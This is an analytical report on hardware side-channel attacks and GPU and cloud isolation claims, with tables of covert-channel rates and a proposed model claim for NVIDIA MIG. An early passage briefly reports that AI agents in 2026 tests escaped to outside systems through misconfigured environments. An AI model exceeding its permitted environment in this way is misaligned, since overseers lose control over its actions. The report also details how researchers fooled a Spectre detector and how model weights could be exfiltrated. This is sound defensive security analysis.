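CISA calls its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* the authoritative source on flaws that attackers have exploited, but a flaw's absence from the catalog is weak evidence that attackers haven't exploited it. According to SecurityWeek, CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, a patch or other remedy exists, and there is reliable evidence of exploitation. A flaw exploited only in attacks that leave no evidence can't meet the last condition. The security company VulnCheck also found dozens of apparently exploited flaws that CISA hadn't listed.

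### Do attackers have easier routes?

The lack of known hardware attacks may mean that attackers don't need them. Even the intruders in the Huntress case, who had an advanced toolkit for escaping from virtual machines, got in through a VPN and used a stolen account. According to Anadolu Agency and Press Trust of India, the AI agents that reached outside systems from Anthropic's tests and an OpenAI training run in 2026 did so through misconfigured test environments and a gap in network filtering, neither of which is a hardware channel.

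Hardware attacks also tend to give an attacker less for the effort. Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* describes a 2026 attack that reads about eight bytes a second and recovered the administrator's password hash. The attacker must already be running a program on the machine, and must then work out the password from the hash. A ransomware gang needs to change or lock data, but a side channel only lets it read data. The gang could use a stolen password or key to change or lock the data, but it can often get those more easily by deceiving an employee.

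This explains the behaviour of most criminals well, but it applies less to an attacker who wants to read one secret unnoticed, because an intrusion through a VPN leaves login records and files that investigators can find.

### Would anyone notice?

Operating systems don't normally log the memory reads and time measurements used in a cache attack, and transient execution leaves no record in a program's results. A company that learns a key was stolen might therefore blame a careless employee or an unknown software flaw. Rowhammer is easier to notice if the hardware records memory errors, but operators can mistakenly attribute these to failing chips.

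Cloudflare has tried to detect Spectre attacks on Workers, its service that runs small programs for many customers. Programs from different customers share one operating-system process, and the software that runs JavaScript keeps them apart, so a program that can read the process's memory may find another customer's data. To prevent this, Cloudflare watched for programs with an unusual rate of wrong branch predictions and moved them to separate processes.

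The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) reports that researchers evaded this defence on the real service. Cloudflare moved a suspicious program only after its current run had ended, and the researchers kept single runs going for five to more than 20 hours. The detector measured wrong predictions relative to another count of processor activity, which the researchers raised by generating network traffic. This kept the result below the alarm threshold.

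The researchers then stole a login token that they had placed in their own victim program. They read up to 12 bits a second with 99.16% accuracy, 360 times the speed of an attack published in 2021, which read 2 bits a minute. They got these results at night, when the servers were 10% to 25% busy. A busier server slowed the attack but didn't prevent it.

Cloudflare had earlier decided not to rely on such attacks being too slow to matter, even though an attacker first has to find the secret and Cloudflare restarted all the processes at least once a week, which changes what is in memory. The later 360-fold increase in speed supports that decision. After the new attack, Cloudflare improved the detector and added stronger barriers inside the process. It called the problem a limitation of its implementation, while the researchers considered the weaknesses fundamental to this way of detecting attacks.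 The researchers have a good case about the misleading count, since the attacker could control part of what the detector measured.

Cloudflare says it found no signs of real exploitation over the previous three years. That is some evidence that none occurred if Cloudflare searched records that the attack would have affected, but if it relied mainly on the detector that the researchers had evaded, it could have missed the same attack by someone else. Google and Amazon also failed to notice L1TF Reloaded.

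### What the silence can tell us

If each attack has a probability d of being discovered and made public, and the attacks are independent, the probability that n attacks all stay hidden is

(1 − d)ⁿ

Suppose d, the chance that an attack becomes public, is only 1%. Ten attacks would then have about a 90% chance of all staying hidden, but 500 attacks would have less than a 1% chance. The lack of public cases is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread use but poor evidence against a few careful operations. The value of d is unknown, but it is probably lower for spies than for criminals, who often sell or share their tools. The ESXi toolkit became public because somebody used it on a network that a security company was watching.

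Providers could estimate how likely they are to detect an attack by having a trusted team attack their production systems without warning the monitoring staff. If the staff caught most of these attacks, a provider's report of no real attacks would be much stronger evidence that none had occurred. Providers could also plant unique keys that exist only in the memory of test virtual machines. If someone later tried to use one, it must have leaked from the machine, though investigators would still have to rule out a software flaw as the cause. To detect Rowhammer, providers could look for clusters of errors in neighbouring memory rows that appear only while a particular tenant's program is running.

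Police and security companies could provide direct evidence by finding a hardware exploit among an attacker's tools, along with data stolen using it. Finding the code alone wouldn't be enough, as the CANVAS case shows. If investigators examined many serious key thefts and could explain nearly all of them by stolen passwords or software flaws, that would support the view that attackers have easier routes.

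### What should operators fix first?

The known attacks justify most operators patching hypervisors and securing remote access and administrator accounts first. Huntress warns that ESXi 6.x and earlier versions no longer receive patches, so their operators need to replace them. The hospital would probably gain more from a provider that installs patches within days than from one that spends the same money on defences against an attack nobody has used.

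Operators still need the hardware defences they already have. Meltdown was fast on unpatched machines, and criminals may have ignored it partly because operating systems blocked it so soon. If operators turned off the patches to regain speed, the attack would become attractive again.

The same priorities may be wrong for an organisation that expects attacks by a state. A state can pay experts for months and wait for a slow attack to finish, and it may value secrecy more than speed. It may also be able to get someone into the data centre to tap a server's memory. Public records are a poor guide to what such an attacker can do. If the dates in the ESXi toolkit are right, somebody may have had the exploit for about a year before CISA listed the flaws.

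An AI company's model weights could justify this kind of effort, since stealing them might save a rival the cost of training the model. Copying a trillion 16-bit weights at one byte a second would take more than 60,000 years, but an attacker could instead steal a key that decrypts a stored copy, or read the weights directly with Rowhammer, as in GPUBreach. A state would presumably also try stolen passwords and software flaws first, but it would have more reason to attack the hardware if the company were well protected against those.

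## What should an isolation claim for a shared AI accelerator say?

A developer who puts valuable model weights on a shared GPU, or a hospital that analyses patient records on one, has to decide whether the vendor's isolation claim covers the attacks they fear. Many published claims make this difficult because they don't describe the attacker and they mix three promises: keeping data secret, keeping it unaltered (integrity), and keeping performance steady.

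### NVIDIA's claims for MIG

In the introduction to its MIG guide, NVIDIA promises that each tenant's program can run "with predictable throughput and latency", even if other tenants overload their own caches and memory. It also promises fault isolation, so that one tenant's crash doesn't stop the others. Both promises are about performance and availability. NVIDIA also mentions "enhanced isolation for customers", but doesn't explain there what a hostile tenant can't learn about the others.

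A leak may hardly affect performance. Gu and colleagues sent data between MIG instances using delays of about 0.7%. A tenant who cares about speed would not notice them, and NVIDIA could reasonably call the latency predictable.

NVIDIA goes further on its product page for MIG and promises secrecy. It calls each instance "fully isolated" and tells researchers who rent part of a GPU that their data is "secure at rest, in transit, and in use". It attributes this protection to confidential computing and lists up to seven "secure tenants" for each of several Blackwell GPUs.

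NVIDIA's technical documents from 2025 don't support this combination. An early NVIDIA white paper on the H100 listed giving a virtual machine part of a GPU as a use of confidential mode. But *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists only modes in which one virtual machine gets one or more whole GPUs. The contents of the release notes published the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) also list only whole-GPU modes. Gu and colleagues couldn't test MIG in confidential mode because NVIDIA hadn't released a driver for it.

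In *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user who had noticed the difference asked whether confidential mode still covered several tenants on one GPU. Another user thought the hardware might support it but hadn't tried it. The product page also covers NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPUs, so the feature it describes may be a later or planned one. Before relying on the feature, the hospital should ask which driver version provides it on its rented GPU.

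### NVIDIA's claims for confidential mode

Nertney and Mandakolathur make a more precise claim. They identify the host as the main attacker, and the aim is to stop it from reading or altering a guest's code and data. They exclude denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks". The hospital can therefore see that NVIDIA promises secrecy and integrity in this mode but doesn't promise that the provider will keep the GPU running.

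The section on side-channel attacks is easy to misunderstand, however. It covers the controller technicians use to manage a server remotely and a port for debugging chips. Confidential mode restricts the controller and disables the port. It also turns off the GPU's performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. This wouldn't stop the attack by Gu and colleagues, who needed only a clock that any GPU program can read. They also report that NVIDIA lists cache side channels as mitigated in its confidential mode.

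The claim about physical attacks has a different problem, which is that it depends on a guarantee that processor makers refuse to give. One of NVIDIA's goals is that circuit boards inserted into memory or PCIe connections (PCIe links a GPU to the rest of the server) "cannot leak data or code". The memory-bus attacks of 2025 defeated this goal for the server's main memory. NVIDIA relies on the processor makers to encrypt that memory, and they exclude such attacks from their guarantees.

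*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, describes the system as proprietary and "difficult to inspect", so customers depend heavily on what NVIDIA writes. But NVIDIA states in its white paper's legal notice that the document is not a warranty. It adds that its products are not designed or warranted for medical equipment, which presumably means devices such as patient monitors, not servers that analyse records. Even so, a hospital that wants a binding promise needs it in a contract, most likely with its cloud provider.

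The provider should list what tenants still share, not just repeat NVIDIA's wording. Microsoft's advice to use MIG for production, for instance, helps a customer choose between ways of sharing a GPU, but doesn't by itself provide that list. Amazon's policy on ordinary processors is a better model because it specifies which cores and caches tenants share on which types of machine.

### Private AI services

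Some customers send prompts to a service instead of renting a GPU. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promises to use the data only to answer the request, to keep none of it afterwards, and to prevent even its own administrators from seeing it. The customer's device sends a request only to servers that prove, through attestation, that they run software Apple has published for outside inspection.

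Apple's promise is mainly about secrecy, and it covers a whole service instead of a list of chip components. The service originally ran on Apple's own chips. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA's confidential computing will help expand the service, and NVIDIA GPUs will run some of Apple's models. Apple's promise to its customers will then depend partly on NVIDIA's promise.

An attacker who can only send prompts to an AI service can't run a GPU kernel that measures memory barriers, but they may still be able to time the service's answers, as in the attacks on prompt caches. An isolation claim for the service therefore has to cover both the hardware and the software that handles different users' requests.

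| Claim | Attacker it describes | Main promise |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's MIG guide | a busy neighbour | steady performance and fault isolation |
| NVIDIA's MIG product page | none in particular | secrecy and steady performance |
| NVIDIA's confidential mode | the host, and people with basic physical access | secrecy and integrity |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | administrators, and intruders in Apple's data centres | secrecy of requests |

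### Who relies on isolation?

People who send private prompts need protection from other users and the operator, but a developer who installs a model on a customer's premises may need protection from the customer. NVIDIA's page describes how Deepgram and Fortanix use confidential computing to keep the weights of a voice model encrypted in such places. The customer can open the server whenever they like, so an isolation claim that excludes physical attacks leaves out much of the protection the developer needs.

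RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels for model weights in 2024. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop criminal gangs and many insiders, and one at level 5 can stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND recommended confidential computing to protect weights while in use. An isolation claim that assumes the attacker has only a tenant's ordinary rights might help a developer reach the lower levels. It can't by itself support level 5, because a state could bribe a technician or tamper with a server before delivery.

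Some proposals for verifying international agreements about AI also depend on isolation. Suppose two countries agree to limit the size of their training runs and let each other's inspectors check what their chips compute. The inspected country controls the machines and has a motive to forge their attestations. It also fears that the inspectors' software will smuggle out its model weights. This is Lampson's confinement problem again, with a foreign government's program processing the private data. The two sides would have to agree on how much information may leave the facility, and then show that nothing leaves by another route.

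### Why the size of the secret matters

If a covert channel has a capacity of C bits a second, sending a secret of b bits takes

t = b / C

A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending it over the memory-barrier channel between MIG instances, at 1,570 bits a second, would take about 5.1 billion seconds, or 160 years. A model that large wouldn't fit in one MIG instance, so a more realistic example is a 7-billion-parameter model with 16 bits per parameter, which takes up 14 gigabytes.

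| Covert channel | Bits a second | 256-bit key | 14 GB model | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's memory controller | 20 | 13 seconds | 180 years | 13,000 years |
| Memory barriers between MIG instances | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 2.3 years | 160 years |
| Page-migration counters on the GH200 | 7,500 | 0.03 seconds | 170 days | 34 years |

The owner of the weights could tolerate the slowest channel, but someone who keeps a key on the machine couldn't tolerate any of the channels if a malicious program could read the key. Changing the key every day wouldn't help, because the program could send out each new one within seconds.

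The rates also add up across machines. Suppose a service runs the same 14 GB model in 100 MIG instances, and an attacker has a sender in each and a receiver beside each. Every pair can transmit a different hundredth of the model, so the whole model leaks in about eight days instead of 2.3 years. The attacker would need to plant a lot of software unnoticed, but a claim still has to state whether its limit applies to one pair of programs or to the whole service.

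GPUBreach gave Lin and colleagues direct access to a GPU's memory with no sender in the victim's program, which makes such calculations irrelevant. An attacker could copy a 14 GB model and send it out over an ordinary gigabit-per-second network connection in about two minutes. The researchers didn't try the attack under MIG, but a limit on covert channels protects weights only while the page tables stay intact.

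### What a testable claim needs

A vendor should first list every component that tenants use, including those that hold no user data. For each component, the claim should state whether the hardware or software partitions it, flushes it between tenants, or leaves it shared. As an example of flushing, NVIDIA's H100 white paper describes how the GPU resets when an operator switches confidential mode on or off, clearing its memory and registers before the next customer can use it. A tester could fill memory with a known pattern, trigger the reset and look for the pattern afterwards.

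The list is hard to complete because tenants also share things like clock speeds. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues experimented on a gaming GPU shared through MPS and found that running any GPU kernel, even an empty one, raised the memory's frequency from 405 to 9,251 megahertz. Another program could read the frequency without special rights, so the researchers used it as a covert channel. Giving each tenant separate memory wouldn't prevent this if all the memory runs at the same speed.

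The claim also has to specify what the attacker can do: whether they can run any GPU kernel or only send prompts, whether they can read a precise clock, whether they control the host, and how long they can spend with the server and with what equipment. Specifying the time and equipment would be more useful than NVIDIA's distinction between "basic" and "sophisticated" physical attacks, since a board that costs less than €50 can defeat some protections.

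For each shared component, the vendor should publish how much it leaks. This is hard because an experiment only establishes how much one group managed to send. In the channel of 1,570 bits a second, the sender produced memory barriers indirectly, by starting GPU kernels. Gu and colleagues chose this method because ordinary programs also start kernels, which makes it useful for side channels. But barriers issued directly from 512 threads slowed ordinary loads in the other instance by 3.2%, compared with 0.6% for starting kernels, so a sender that issued them directly might well be faster. The vendor should therefore state whether its figure is an upper limit derived from how the hardware works or only the rate of the best known attack.

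Covert-channel rates also don't measure what an unwilling victim reveals. Identifying one of 20 equally likely language models gives the attacker at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and learning which of 71 possible lengths an answer has gives at most about 6.1 bits. Those few bits may be all the attacker wants, as with the hospital's scan reports. The vendor should describe such inferences in words and report the tests behind them.

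Finally, the claim needs exclusions and a rule for revising it. When Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025, the company replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. A customer who reads only a product page might never see such an update. A better claim would have a version number, list the chips and drivers it covers, and commit the vendor to telling customers, within a fixed time, when an attack exceeds a published limit.

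### A claim for MIG

Most of the component list for MIG already exists, scattered across NVIDIA's documents and other people's experiments. Miao and colleagues reported that the instances share the PCIe link's bandwidth. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite MIGraine, an attack that exploits page faults across instances even when each instance belongs to a separate virtual GPU.

| Component | Status between MIG instances |
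|---|---|
| Multiprocessors, memory controllers, DRAM buses | partitioned, according to NVIDIA |
| Contents of the level-2 cache | partitioned; Gu and colleagues confirmed this on an H100 |
| Effects of memory barriers | shared |
| Last-level TLB | shared on Ampere; mitigated on Hopper, according to NVIDIA |
| PCIe link to the host | shared |
| Page-migration counters | shared on the GH200 |
| Handling of page faults | leaks, even with virtual GPUs |
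| GPU driver | shared if tenants use containers |
| Memory frequency | not tested under MIG |

For an H100, NVIDIA could turn this into a claim along the following lines:

> Tenants in different MIG instances may run any GPU kernel and read the GPU's clock, but they have no administrator rights. They can't read or change each other's GPU memory. They share the PCIe link and the effects of memory barriers. Two cooperating tenants can send at least 1,570 bits a second through the barriers and X bits a second through the link. A tenant may be able to tell which known language model another is running and how long its answers are. This claim excludes Rowhammer, flaws in the driver and physical access. We will notify customers within 30 days of confirming a faster channel.

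NVIDIA would have to measure X. An outside laboratory could then check the claim, and the hospital could compare it with its own data. The owner of valuable weights would probably worry more about the exclusion of Rowhammer than about the two rates, and could ask NVIDIA to test for it separately.

NVIDIA can't rely on keeping these details secret, although publishing the list might show attackers where to look. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite a published patent application that already describes page-migration counters as a limited pool, and they worked out the rest by experiment. Not publishing the list has mostly kept the information from customers, who have less time than attackers to investigate.

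### Are coarse leaks acceptable?

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that such a coarse leak isn't a security issue, and for many customers that is reasonable. A student who trains a small model on public images loses nothing if another user of the accelerator learns which model it is. The paper's reviewers accepted it, but they also noted that recovering a model's inputs or outputs would have made it stronger.

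Exclusive hardware is also expensive. An operator can divide one of the GPUs in NVIDIA's GB200 system into seven instances with 23 GB of memory each, or keep it as a single instance with 186 GB. A tenant that needs 20 GB but insists on a whole GPU pays for about eight times the memory of a 23 GB instance and leaves most of it idle. If NVIDIA removed every small timing difference in hardware, GPUs would presumably be slower or more expensive for all customers, including those who don't need the protection.

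NVIDIA can't judge how much a leak matters without knowing what the customer is protecting. It also can't easily defend marketing instances as "fully isolated" while dismissing a leak between them as too coarse to matter. If it disclosed the leak, customers could decide which work to run on a shared GPU. The hospital might train a model on public scans in a cheap MIG instance and pay for a whole GPU only when it handles patient records or keys.
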